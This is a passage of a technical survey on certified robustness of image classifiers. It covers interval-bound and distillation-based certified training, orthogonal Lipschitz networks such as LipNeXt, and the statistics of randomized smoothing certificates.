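The total is never negative, and it reaches zero only if some assignment satisfies every condition. A program that could always tell whether the total stays above zero could therefore solve any satisfiability problem. A linear program can quickly confirm a counterexample if we know which ReLUs are on and off there, so the search for a counterexample is in NP.

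This applies to the hardest cases, and the practical limit depends on the network. Zhang, Weng and colleagues report that Reluplex, Katz's verifier, could take several hours on a network with 300 neurons. Current verifiers use fast linear bounds on graphics processors and regularly certify images on networks with 17 million parameters, but only if the networks were trained for verification.

### Certified training

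Adversarial training doesn't prepare a network in this way. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) trained a seven-layer network with PGD on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, then ran a branch-and-bound verifier for up to ten minutes per image. The network kept 73.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, but the verifier certified only 1.2% of the first 500 test images. At 8/255, accuracy under AutoAttack was 41.6% and the verifier certified none of the images. The network may well be robust on most of the images it still classified correctly under attack, but the verifier could not prove it in the time allowed.

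Certified training uses the bounds in the training loss. The interval bound propagation (IBP) version computes the ordinary loss from the lower bound on the correct class's score and the upper bound on every other class's score. Training then minimizes this loss, which is an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

Training on this loss from the start is unstable, so Gowal and colleagues began with the ordinary loss, raised ε slowly from zero and gradually gave the bound more weight. Their main finding was that IBP bounds, which are very loose on an ordinary network, become tight on one trained with them. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, they raised the best certified accuracy for a single network from 21.8% to 32.0%. They also certified 6.1% of ImageNet images, shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, at a radius of 1/255, where random guessing among the 1,000 classes would have scored 0.1%.

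The adaptation also lowers accuracy on clean images, because keeping the intervals narrow rules out some weights that would be useful for classification.

### Why loose bounds train better networks

One would expect tighter bounds to cost less accuracy. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, compared five kinds of bound and found nearly the reverse. They measured tightness on an ordinarily trained MNIST network as the area under the curve of certified images against radius, so a higher number means a tighter bound. They then trained networks with each bound and certified them with the same bound:

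| Bound | Tightness | Certified accuracy, MNIST at 0.3 | Certified accuracy, CIFAR-10 at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | Out of memory |

HBox handles affine layers exactly and uses intervals only at unstable ReLUs. DeepZ encloses each unstable ReLU between two parallel lines. CROWN-IBP (R) uses intervals inside the network and CROWN for the final bound. Tighter bounds sometimes beat IBP. On one small network for a dataset of clothing images, for example, CROWN-IBP (R) narrowly beat it, by 41.1% to 40.4%. But no tighter bound beat IBP consistently.

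The comparison with hBox shows that the problem is optimisation. HBox is provably tighter than IBP on every network, so it certifies every image that IBP does. The best network certifiable with hBox is therefore at least as good as the best one for IBP, and gradient descent must be failing to find it.

Jovanović and colleagues blame two properties of the training loss, one of which is discontinuity. Take the network ReLU(x + w₀) + 1, with x between −1 and 1 and a single trainable weight w₀. While w₀ is zero or slightly negative, CROWN uses 0 as the lower line, and the lower bound on the output is 1. As soon as w₀ is positive, CROWN switches to the other line and the bound drops to w₀, which is close to zero. The gradient on either side does not reflect this jump, so a training step can cross it and not recover.

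The other property is sensitivity, or how complicated the bounds are as functions of the weights. If the first layer's weights move a short distance in one direction, each IBP bound changes piecewise linearly. CROWN and DeepZ use slopes of the form u/(u − l), which also depend on the weights, so each layer multiplies and divides more expressions. The degree of the resulting function can grow exponentially with depth, which creates local optima where training gets stuck.

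IBP is the only one of the five bounds that avoids both problems. This fits the results, but comparing five bounds on two properties is not strong evidence that those properties caused the results. Jovanović and colleagues also modified the other bounds to remove one problem at a time. None of the modified versions beat IBP, usually because fixing one property damaged another.

In *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) tested the explanation more directly by averaging the training loss over small random changes to the weights, which smooths out jumps and shallow local optima. (Randomized smoothing, by contrast, adds noise to the input.) If a rough loss holds tight bounds back, smoothing it should help, and at small radii it did. On a small CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, smoothing raised certified accuracy with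 CROWN's bounds from 36.7% to 39.0%, above the 37.7% that IBP reached with ordinary training. At 8/255 it did not help, and ordinary IBP training stayed ahead by 25.7% to 22.2%. The roughness of the loss therefore seems to explain the paradox at small radii, but large radii need another explanation.

Using a form of smoothing that requires less computation, Balauca and colleagues reached 59.3% at 2/255 on a network with 1.25 million parameters, three points better than a leading interval-based method on the same network. But CROWN's bounds take too much computation to use in training the seven-layer network with 17 million parameters that most of the field uses, and the interval-based method reached 63.2% on that larger network.

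### Losses that combine attacks with bounds

That interval-based method was MTL-IBP, one of several that mix adversarial and certified training. The true worst-case loss lies between the attack's estimate and the IBP bound. The mixed losses have a weight w that moves them continuously from pure adversarial training at w = 0 to pure IBP training at w = 1:

- SABR finds an adversarial point with an attack and applies IBP to a small box that contains it, with half-width wε instead of ε.
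- CC-IBP mixes the leads of the correct class over the other classes. It takes (1 − w) times the lead at the attacked point plus w times the IBP lower bound, and computes the loss from the result.
- MTL-IBP computes the two losses separately and adds them, with weights 1 − w and w.

On the network f, an attack finds the true minimum of 0.5 at x = 1, while IBP gives a lower bound of −0.5. With w = 0.25, CC-IBP trains on a score of 0.75 × 0.5 − 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.25. SABR can place its small box at [0.5, 1], where one ReLU is stable at zero and the interval bound is exactly 0.5. With the usual logistic loss, MTL-IBP gives a slightly higher loss than CC-IBP (0.599 against 0.576) because the loss is convex.

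None of these losses is guaranteed to be an upper bound when w is below 1. This doesn't weaken the certificates, because a separate verifier checks the finished network, but it does make verification harder. The network's intervals are no longer tight enough for IBP alone to certify most images. The mixed losses became practical only because branch and bound could handle the images that IBP couldn't certify.

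De Palma improved on them with distillation, in which one network (the student) learns from another (the teacher). The teacher was an adversarially trained network with the same architecture. An extra term in the loss pulled the student's last hidden layer on perturbed images towards the teacher's on clean images. De Palma computed this term with the same mixture of attack and interval bounds as CC-IBP, and called the combination CC-Dist. These are the averages over six training runs, at the ℓ∞ radii shown:

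| Dataset and radius | Clean, CC-IBP | Clean, CC-Dist | AutoAttack, CC-Dist | Certified, CC-IBP | Certified, CC-Dist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.8% | 81.6% | 70.6% | 63.5% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.1% | 55.2% | 36.4% | 34.9% | 35.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 41.3% | 43.9% | 32.3% | 26.5% | 27.6% |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64, 1/255 | 26.4% | 28.6% | 18.4% | 13.6% | 14.1% |

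The gain in certified accuracy at 8/255 is within the noise. The other gains are real but small. Even small gains are somewhat surprising, since the CIFAR-10 teachers were themselves almost impossible to certify. Teachers trained only on clean images gave worse results.

At 8/255, this network's accuracy under attack is only 1.3 points above its certified accuracy, so its true robust accuracy is known to within 1.3 points, but it is low. Its teacher classified 78.2% of clean images correctly and 41.6% under AutoAttack, compared with 55.1% and 36.8% for one of the students. The best adversarially trained network on RobustBench reaches 75.28% under attack at this radius, about twice the accuracy anyone can certify for a ReLU network.

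### How much certified training has improved

Each of these methods has settings that trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy, but papers usually report only one choice. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, compared whole trade-off curves. For each of four methods, they ran an automated search with 300 trials per benchmark and kept the settings that no other setting beat on both measures.

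On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, all four methods contributed to the combined curve. SABR and MTL-IBP did best when certified accuracy mattered most, and the older plain IBP and CROWN-IBP did best at higher clean accuracies, but the differences were modest throughout. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at large radii has been marginal since IBP training began. Some of the apparent progress came from earlier comparisons that tuned the older methods poorly. With better settings, CROWN-IBP gained nearly six points of clean accuracy at 2/255 over the best published results.

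At small radii, the newer methods did outperform the older ones, and by more than originally reported. Tuning alone raised SABR's clean and certified accuracy by over one point each at 2/255, and MTL-IBP's by about two points each on Tiny ImageNet. These gains are about as large as those De Palma got from distillation, so it is hard to say how much of distillation's advantage would remain if methods with and without it were tuned the same way.

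Researchers in this field commonly choose their settings by looking at results on the test images, which makes the published percentages too high as predictions for new images. Kaulen and colleagues did the same in their search for comparability, but when they repeated the CIFAR-10 searches with a separate validation set, every curve got worse. The certificates for individual test images are still valid, since each is a proof about one image and one network.

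Computing time also makes fair comparison harder. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, verifying the selected MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 took 1,311 hours. Lowering the limit to 100 seconds cut this to 208 hours and left the trade-off curve unchanged.

### Lipschitz certificates

Lipschitz networks avoid this cost because their certificates need no search. They depend on one number, the Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the network's output scores can change as the input moves. Suppose that the correct class leads its closest rival by a margin M. Under an ℓ₂ limit, a perturbation δ moves the list of scores by a distance of at most L‖δ‖₂. The most efficient way to close the gap is to lower one score and raise the other equally, which reduces the lead by √2 for each unit of distance. The label is therefore safe for every perturbation smaller than

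M / (√2 L).

If there is only one score, the radius is |f(x)|/L. For the linear classifier from earlier, where L = 5, this is 2/5 again.

A large margin does not guarantee much robustness unless L is known and small. Brau and colleagues plot the margin of an ordinary ResNet-56, a common image classifier, around one CIFAR-10 picture. It starts at 10.2 and falls to zero within an ℓ₂ distance of about 0.07. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 has a much smaller margin on the same picture, but its certified radius is about 0.24.

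Computing L exactly is hard, but multiplying the constants of the individual layers easily gives an upper bound. The constant of an affine layer is the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector. The product is usually far too large. In the network f, the first layer turns x into the pair (x, −x), which stretches distances by √2, and the last layer can stretch them by √2 again. The product is 2, although the score never changes faster than x does. At x = 0, where the score is 1.5, the product certifies a radius of 0.75, but the true distance to the decision boundary is 1.5. If the bound overestimated the constant of each of ten consecutive blocks by a factor of two, the certified radius would be about a thousand times too small.

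Researchers therefore build networks in which the product is tight. They mainly use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length, so each affine layer has a constant of exactly 1 in every direction. A penalty in the training loss pushes the weights towards orthogonality but rarely makes them exactly orthogonal. A stricter approach computes an orthogonal matrix from unconstrained parameters at every step, for instance as the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ. This guarantees orthogonality but slows training, especially for convolutions. ReLUs can also make the product loose because they set every negative input to zero, so designers usually replace them with absolute values or with functions that sort their inputs.

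A Lipschitz constant of 1 guarantees valid certificates, but the certified radii can be too small to be useful if the margins are small. Training losses for these networks typically subtract √2·ε from the correct class's score, which encourages margins large enough to certify radius ε.

### LipNeXt

Until recently, most Lipschitz networks had no more than 32 million parameters, and they did badly on ImageNet. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, January 2026) scaled them up to two billion parameters by reducing the computation needed to keep weight matrices orthogonal. Its optimiser starts with orthogonal matrices and multiplies each one by a small rotation at every step, so they stay orthogonal. The exact formula for the rotation is a matrix exponential, which takes a lot of computation. Because large networks train with small steps, the first few terms of its series are accurate enough, and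 an exact correction once per epoch removes the accumulated error.

LipNeXt also has no convolutions. Hu and colleagues proved that a single-channel convolution that wraps around at the image's edges preserves all distances only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and possibly flips its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one position in each direction and uses orthogonal matrices to mix the channels before and after.

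On ImageNet they trained separate networks for two ℓ₂ radii:

| Network | Parameters | Clean and certified accuracy at radius 1 | Clean and certified accuracy at radius 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 18.8%, 14.2% | 45.6%, 35.0% |
| BRONet, with generated training images | 86 million | Not reported | 52.3%, 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 40.2%, 21.1% | 55.9%, 40.3% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 41.0%, 22.4% | 57.0%, 41.2% |

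Radius 1 is the harder test and the one usually used for randomized smoothing. LipNeXt's improvement at this radius is large, but it is measured against a network about forty times smaller. At 36/255, the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt beat BRONet by only half a point, but BRONet had extra training images from a generative model. Doubling LipNeXt's size added about one point of certified accuracy at either radius. In smaller experiments on 400 of the ImageNet classes, results kept improving as networks got wider, while going from 32 to 128 layers raised certified accuracy at radius 1 only from 26.2% to 26.8%.

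These radii are hard to compare with the ℓ∞ results. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the corners of the ℓ∞ ball of radius 2/255 are at an ℓ₂ distance of 0.43 from the center, and those of the 8/255 ball are at 1.74. The largest LipNeXt model for CIFAR-10, which also trained on generated images, classified 92.7% of clean images correctly and certified 55.8% at an ℓ₂ radius of 108/255, or about 0.42. At a slightly larger radius, its certificates would cover the whole 2/255 ball, for which CC-Dist certified 64.4% of images with much lower clean accuracy. Accuracy in attack tests is far higher than either certified figure, with the RobustBench leader keeping 87.28% under AutoAttack at an ℓ₂ radius of 0.5.

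Lipschitz certificates are proved for exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Brau and colleagues describe a formal check of GloRo, an earlier Lipschitz method, that found exploitable errors in its reference code. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although attacks found adversarial examples within that radius. A common algorithm for estimating how much a matrix can stretch a vector approaches the answer from below, so stopping it early makes the Lipschitz bound L too small and the certified radius too large. LipNeXt avoids that algorithm, but it trains in 16-bit arithmetic, so rounding leaves its layers only approximately orthogonal. A deterministic certificate involves no sampling, but it can still be wrong if the program that issues it contains mistakes.

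### What each method demands of the architecture

The methods differ in how much of the network's design they dictate:

| Method | Architecture | Training | Cost per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | Affine layers and increasing activations | On interval bounds | About two runs of the network |
| CROWN | Activations with known upper and lower lines | On bounds, if the certificates are to be useful | Grows quickly with depth |
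| Branch and bound | Usually ReLUs or other piecewise linear activations | On bounds or a mixed loss | Up to 10 or 17 minutes in recent studies |
| Lipschitz certificate | Every layer must have a known, small constant | On margins | One run of the network |

IBP and CROWN work on most standard convolutional networks, including ones already trained, but they seldom certify much unless the network was trained with bounds. Lipschitz methods require every layer to be redesigned, but each certificate then takes almost no extra computation. The choice also depends on the norm. Lipschitz networks are strongest in ℓ₂, and interval methods are used mostly for ℓ∞. But De Palma points out that specialised Lipschitz networks for ℓ∞, such as SortNet, do better than ReLU networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and suspects that ReLU networks have reached a fundamental limit there.

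The Lipschitz approach works poorly for transformers, the architecture behind language models. Their attention layers multiply one function of the input by another, so the output's rate of change can increase without limit as the input grows, and no finite Lipschitz constant exists. Several groups have designed substitutes with bounded constants. As of October 2026, though, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

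## Randomized smoothing and its probabilistic certificate

Randomized smoothing avoids the problem with attention layers because it never looks inside the network. The base classifier f can be any program that returns a label for an image, and the smoothed classifier g returns the most common label that f gives to copies of x with fresh Gaussian noise. Formally,

g(x) = the class c with the largest Pr over η [ f(x + η) = c ], where η ~ N(0, σ²I).

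N(0, σ²I) means that each pixel value receives an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The same σ applies to every input. pA is the probability that f assigns a noisy copy to the most common class, A, and pB is the probability that it assigns one to the runner-up, B.

The noise is far larger than the perturbations it protects against. An ImageNet picture has 150,528 values at the usual resolution, so noise with σ = 0.5 moves it an ℓ₂ distance of about 194, while the certified radii at this noise level are below 2. An adversary who moves x a short distance moves the cloud of noisy copies by the same distance. If that distance is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds largely overlap, so the vote can't change much.

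The certificate covers g only. The base classifier may be as easy to fool as any other network.

### From differential privacy to a tight radius

Others had already tried noisy voting as a defence, but without proving that it was robust. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) gave a proof based on differential privacy, a framework for publishing statistics about a database without exposing anybody's record. A randomized computation is differentially private if changing one record barely changes the probability of any result. Lecuyer and colleagues treated the image as the database and its pixels as the records.

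In their argument, the noise guarantees that the probability of any outcome at x is at most e^β times its probability at x + δ, plus a small constant γ, and the same holds in the other direction. After the attack, class A therefore keeps a probability of at least (pA − γ)/e^β, and B has at most e^β·pB + γ. Class A still wins if

pA > e^(2β)·pB + (1 + e^β)γ.

For Gaussian noise, a standard result gives the β and γ required for a perturbation of a given size. Lecuyer and colleagues point out that this test has no failure probability, even when γ is above zero. They obtained the first certified classifier for ImageNet by putting the noise into a small network in front of Inception, an existing image classifier.

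Their radius was much smaller than it needed to be. Bai Li and co-workers improved it with Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and Cohen and colleagues then proved the best possible one:

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33. With pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the certified radius is 0.55σ from the privacy argument, 1.91σ from the Rényi argument and 2.33σ from the new formula. The formula also holds if any lower bound replaces pA and any upper bound replaces pB.

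### Proof for two classes

Suppose there are only two classes, and f returns A with probability pA > 1/2 on noisy copies of x. After an adversary adds δ to x, g still returns A if f returns A on more than half of the noisy copies of x + δ. The proof assumes nothing else about f, so we have to find the base classifier that makes this share as small as possible.

Let U be the region where f returns A. It must have probability pA under the noise cloud around x, and the worst U has the least possible probability under the cloud around x + δ. At any point z, the ratio of the two densities is

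density around x + δ / density around x = exp( δ·(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²) ).

This ratio depends only on how far z lies in the direction of δ. The worst U contains the points where the ratio is lowest, so it is everything on the near side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result on statistical tests, shows that no region with probability pA around x has a lower probability around x + δ than the half-space. Call the half-space S, and let t be the ratio of the density around x + δ to the density around x on its boundary. Any other region with probability pA around x must omit part of S and include a part outside S that is equally probable around x. The ratio is at most t in the omitted part and above t in the added part, so the exchange cannot lower the probability around x + δ.

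The worst base classifier is therefore linear, and only one dimension matters. Its boundary lies at distance σΦ⁻¹(pA) from x. The adversary's step brings the centre of the cloud closer to it by ‖δ‖₂, so the share of A becomes

Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖₂/σ),

which is above one half exactly when ‖δ‖₂ < σΦ⁻¹(pA). This is the general formula with pB = 1 − pA.

For example, σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.99 give a radius of 1.16. In the worst case, a perturbation of length 0.5 reduces the share of A to 91%, one of length 1 reduces it to 63%, and one of length 1.2 reduces it to 47%, which changes the label.

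With more than two classes, Cohen and colleagues apply the lemma twice. The share of A falls no lower than Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖₂/σ), and the share of any other class rises no higher than Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖₂/σ). These bounds are equal when ‖δ‖₂ = R.

### Why no larger ball is possible

The same linear classifier shows that no method can certify a larger radius from pA and pB alone. For any δ longer than R, this classifier has exactly the observed probabilities at x, so those probabilities cannot rule it out, yet its smoothed version changes label at x + δ. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the perturbations certifiable from these two probabilities form exactly an ℓ₂ ball, so no larger set of any shape can be certified.

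If f is linear, the certificate is exact. The earlier classifier with score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 has its boundary at distance 0.4 from (1, 1). With σ = 0.2, this distance is two standard deviations, so pA = Φ(2) ≈ 0.977 and R = 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, which equals the true radius.

For other base classifiers, the true radius of g can be much larger than the certified radius, because the certificate uses only two vote shares at one point, and these don't determine the shape of the regions. For example, suppose the input is one-dimensional, σ = 1, and f returns B between −0.61 and 0.61 and A everywhere else. At x = 0, A gets 54% of the votes, and the certified radius is about 0.1. At every other x, B gets an even smaller share of the votes than at 0, so g returns A for every input and its true radius is infinite.

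Smoothing can also be seen as a way to get the Lipschitz property that the networks of the previous section got from orthogonal matrices. Cohen and colleagues note that later work proved that, for any f, Φ⁻¹ of a class's vote share changes by at most 1/σ per unit of ℓ₂ distance. Dividing the margin Φ⁻¹(pA) by this Lipschitz constant gives the certified radius σΦ⁻¹(pA) again.

### From votes to a certificate

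For a neural network, nobody can compute pA exactly, so it has to come from a sample. The procedure of Cohen and colleagues works as follows:

1. Run f on a small batch of noisy copies, typically 100, and take the most common label as the candidate class.
2. Run f on n fresh noisy copies, typically 100,000, and count the k votes for the candidate.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound p̲ on the candidate's true probability, which is too high with probability at most α.
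4. If p̲ > 1/2, return the candidate and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p̲). Otherwise abstain.

The two batches have to be separate because, if the same samples were used to choose the candidate and estimate its probability, a class overrepresented by chance would be more likely to become the candidate, and its count would be too high on average. A wrong guess in step 1 does not invalidate the guarantee, because a candidate whose true probability is below one half will nearly always fail step 4. The procedure uses 1 − p̲ as its upper bound on pB. This weakens the certificate only slightly when most of the remaining votes go to one other class, which Cohen and colleagues found to be typical.

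Step 3 uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, which dates from 1934. If the candidate gets k > 0 of n votes, the bound is the value of p at which k or more votes would have probability exactly α. At any smaller p, that probability would be below α. With two draws and α = 0.05, the bound is 0 if the candidate gets no votes, about 0.025 if it gets one (since 1 − (1 − 0.025)² ≈ 0.05), and √0.05 ≈ 0.224 if it gets both. *Double Down on Defense* (2026), which applies smoothing to systems that match altered copies of images, gives the form that software uses: the α quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1, or zero if k = 0.

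If 99,000 of an image's 100,000 draws are classified as the candidate class and α = 0.001, the lower bound on pA is about 0.9890, slightly below the observed 0.99, and the radius is about 2.29σ. If pA were known to be exactly 0.99, the radius would rise only to 2.33σ.

For the other image, all 100,000 votes agree. This doesn't show that pA = 1, because f might return another label on a tiny share of the noise that the sample missed. A class with true probability p wins all n votes with probability pⁿ, and setting this equal to α gives

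p̲ = α^(1/n) = 0.001^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.99993.

The radius is about 3.81σ. No sample of this size can certify more, even if f returns the same label for every possible image and g is robust at any distance. The cap rises slowly with n:

| Draws, all in agreement | Lower bound on pA | Largest certifiable radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
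| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999993 | 4.35σ |

Certifying a radius of 4σ takes about 218,000 draws that all give the same class. The number of draws therefore caps the certified radius, which is why graphs of certified accuracy against radius fall suddenly to zero. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 draws, the cap is 1.91, and the ImageNet classifier that Cohen and colleagues built at this noise level had 29% certified accuracy at radius 1.5 but none at radius 2. A larger σ raises the cap but also makes the noisy images harder to classify.

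Vote shares must be computed over all n draws. Some systems discard noisy copies on which the base classifier is unsure and report vote shares among the rest. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) show in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* that putting such a share into the formula can produce a false radius. The theorem bounds how fast the probability of a fixed region changes as the noise distribution moves. If a system discards nine copies in ten and 90% of the rest vote for A, the region of inputs that are kept and classified as A has probability 0.09, while the reported share is 0.9.

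In one of Khilji and colleagues' examples, f has a single input, σ = 1, and a filter keeps only draws below −1 (which vote for one label) or above 1 (for the other). At x = −0.1 the leading label gets 57.6% of the surviving votes, which would give a radius of 0.19, but the leading label changes at x = 0, only 0.1 away. Over all draws, the labels have probabilities Φ(−0.9) and Φ(−1.1), and the formula gives (−0.9 + 1.1)/2 = 0.1, the exact distance. Khilji and colleagues also found label changes inside the claimed radii of an existing system with a confidence filter. Dividing by the number of surviving votes is safe in special cases, such as when the filter keeps a convex region.

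### What α covers

The theorem that converts pA into a radius is deterministic, so the only random quantity is the estimate p̲. If p̲ ≤ pA, then g returns the same label for every perturbation shorter than σΦ⁻¹(p̲). The probability that sampling gives p̲ > pA is at most α.

An overestimate makes the certificate false only if the label changes within the slightly inflated radius, which requires the boundary of g to be nearly as close as the theorem allows. The boundary is that close when f is linear, but it is often farther away when f is a neural network, so the real rate of false certificates is probably below α.

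These chances add up over a test set. Cohen and colleagues certified 500 ImageNet images at α = 0.001, so the chance that at least one of the certificates is false is at most 500 × 0.001 = 0.5. If the draws for different images are independent, the limit is slightly lower, at 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39. A table of certified accuracies can therefore easily contain a false certificate, but it is very unlikely to contain many. Cohen and colleagues derive a correction for this. If the procedure returns the correct label and a radius above r for a share Y/m of m images, then with probability at least 1 − ρ the true certified accuracy at r is at least

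(1/(1 − α)) × (Y/m − α − √(2α(1 − α) ln(1/ρ)/m) − ln(1/ρ)/(3m)).

With 49% of 500 images and ρ = 0.001, this comes to 48.0%. Papers usually leave the correction out and report the 49%.

Running each of the 500 certificates at α = 0.001/500 gives 99.9% confidence that they all hold together, and it reduces the radii only slightly. The radius for 99,000 votes out of 100,000 falls from 2.29σ to 2.27σ, and the cap falls from 3.81σ to 3.65σ.

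The certificate describes the exact vote, but a deployed system has to estimate this vote too. Cohen and colleagues use a separate prediction procedure, which compares the counts of the two leading classes and abstains unless a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven with probability at most α. It returns a label other than g(x) with probability at most α. The certificate is also wrong with probability at most α, so an attacked image inside the certified radius receives a wrong label with probability at most 2α.

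The attacker may still be able to force an abstention. With 100 draws, two classes and α = 0.001, the winner needs at least 67 votes to avoid an abstention. In the earlier example, a perturbation of length 1, inside the certified radius of 1.16, reduced the share of A to 63% in the worst case, and the procedure would then abstain more than three-quarters of the time. On unattacked ImageNet images at σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues' classifier abstained on 12% with 100 draws and 1% with 10,000. They suggest certifying a smaller radius, within which A keeps a comfortable lead. Keeping its share above 60% in the example would mean reducing the radius from 1.16 to 1.04.

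### Tighter estimates and fewer draws

Sampling is the slow part of certification. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds per ImageNet image on one graphics card, and *RRISE* (2026) puts the time to certify all 50,000 validation images at over 1,500 GPU-hours. In *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, Voráček (2024) asked how much of this sampling is necessary.

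He first checked whether the Clopper–Pearson bound is more conservative than necessary. A sample of n votes has only n + 1 possible counts, so the bound can take only n + 1 values, and its failure rate is below α for most values of pA. When pA is above α^(1/n), the bound never fails, so it is too cautious for the images with the largest radii.

Voráček fixes this by drawing one extra random number W between 0 and 1 and using it to interpolate between the bounds for k and k + 1 votes. This makes the failure rate exactly α for every pA, and he proves that no other valid interval does better. When all votes agree, the new bound is (α/W)^(1/n), up to a maximum of 1. For W = 0.5 and the usual 100,000 draws, this raises the maximum certified radius only slightly, from 3.81σ to 3.84σ.

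Stopping early saves much more. Most papers only report whether an image is certifiable at a given radius r, which requires pA to exceed Φ(r/σ). For r = 0.5 and σ = 1 the threshold is 0.69, and a few hundred votes are enough to decide most cases. But a researcher can't recompute the Clopper–Pearson bound after each vote and stop once it passes the threshold, because each check adds another chance of error. If a fixed sample of 100,000 draws falls just short, the test has already used all of α, so further draws can't be used.

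Voráček solves both problems with confidence sequences. A confidence sequence gives an interval for pA after every draw, and with probability at least 1 − α, all the intervals contain pA. One version updates the interval only after 2, 4, 8, 16, ... draws and limits the k-th update's probability of failure to α/(k(k + 1)), so that the limits sum to α.

Another version uses betting. For each candidate value p, a hypothetical gambler starts with one coin and bets on every vote at odds that would be fair if pA were p. In a fair game, the chance of ever reaching 1,000 coins is at most 1 in 1,000, so if the gambler reaches 1,000 coins, the method rules out p at α = 0.001. Bet sizes depend only on the votes so far, so the same sequence of bets works for every p.

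On CIFAR-10 with σ = 1, Voráček compared these methods with an earlier one by Horváth and co-workers, which tries samples of 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 in turn and gives each a quarter of α:

| Radius to decide | Earlier method | Betting | Doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,976 draws | 531 | 635 |
| 1.25 | 3,593 draws | 2,169 | 2,557 |
| 2 | 4,623 draws | 2,130 | 2,670 |

These per-image averages are all a small fraction of 100,000. The saving applies to a yes-or-no answer at one radius. Finding an image's largest certifiable radius still takes a large sample, because the cap applies to any method that counts votes.

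*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) improves the bound on pB. Suppose class A has 45% of the votes, the runner-up has 10%, and many other classes share the rest. The usual shortcut, pB ≤ 1 − pA, leads to an abstention because pA is below one half, but the true probabilities give a radius of 0.58σ. However, bounding each class separately requires dividing α among all the classes, and ImageNet has 1,000. The paper's method of partitioning the classes typically reduces the number of separate bounds to between three and five.

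*RRISE* trains a second network to predict the vote shares directly. It calibrates the predictions once on held-out data and then needs no sampling for each new image. However, the guarantee becomes marginal and no longer holds for each input separately, as with the proxy certificates in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*.

### Noise for other capability sets

The Neyman–Pearson argument does not require Gaussian noise, and *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan et al., 2020) states it for any noise distribution. The paper defines a growth function, which gives the largest probability a region can have after a shift δ if it had probability p before. The smoothed classifier is robust when the region where f does not return A, which has probability 1 − pA before the shift, stays below probability one half for every δ in the capability set. The worst region again consists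 of the points where the density ratio most favours the attacker, but for most distributions it is no longer a half-space.

Uniform noise gives a certificate for ℓ₁ balls with a particularly simple proof. If each entry receives noise between −λ and λ, the noisy copies of x fill a box with sides of length 2λ. A perturbation δ shifts the box, and at most a fraction ‖δ‖₁/(2λ) of the shifted box lies outside the original. The votes in the overlap stay the same, so the share of votes for A falls from pA by at most this fraction, and A keeps its majority if ‖δ‖₁ < 2λ(pA − 1/2).

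Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, collect the known formulas, which include these for two classes and inputs with d entries:

| Noise on each entry | Capability set | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, standard deviation σ | ℓ₂ ball | σΦ⁻¹(pA) |
| Gaussian, standard deviation σ | ℓ₁ ball | σΦ⁻¹(pA) |
| Gaussian, standard deviation σ | ℓ∞ ball | σΦ⁻¹(pA)/√d |
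| Laplace, scale λ | ℓ₁ ball | −λ ln(2(1 − pA)) |
| Uniform from −λ to λ | ℓ₁ ball | 2λ(pA − 1/2) |

The ℓ∞ radius shrinks as images get larger, and this is close to unavoidable for any noise. For ℓ₁, if Laplace and uniform noise both have a standard deviation of 1, Laplace noise certifies the larger radius at pA = 0.99 (2.77 against 1.70), but uniform noise does better at pA = 0.7 (0.69 against 0.36). The better choice depends on how well a network can classify under each kind of noise, and Yang and colleagues got clearly higher ℓ₁ certified accuracies with uniform noise.

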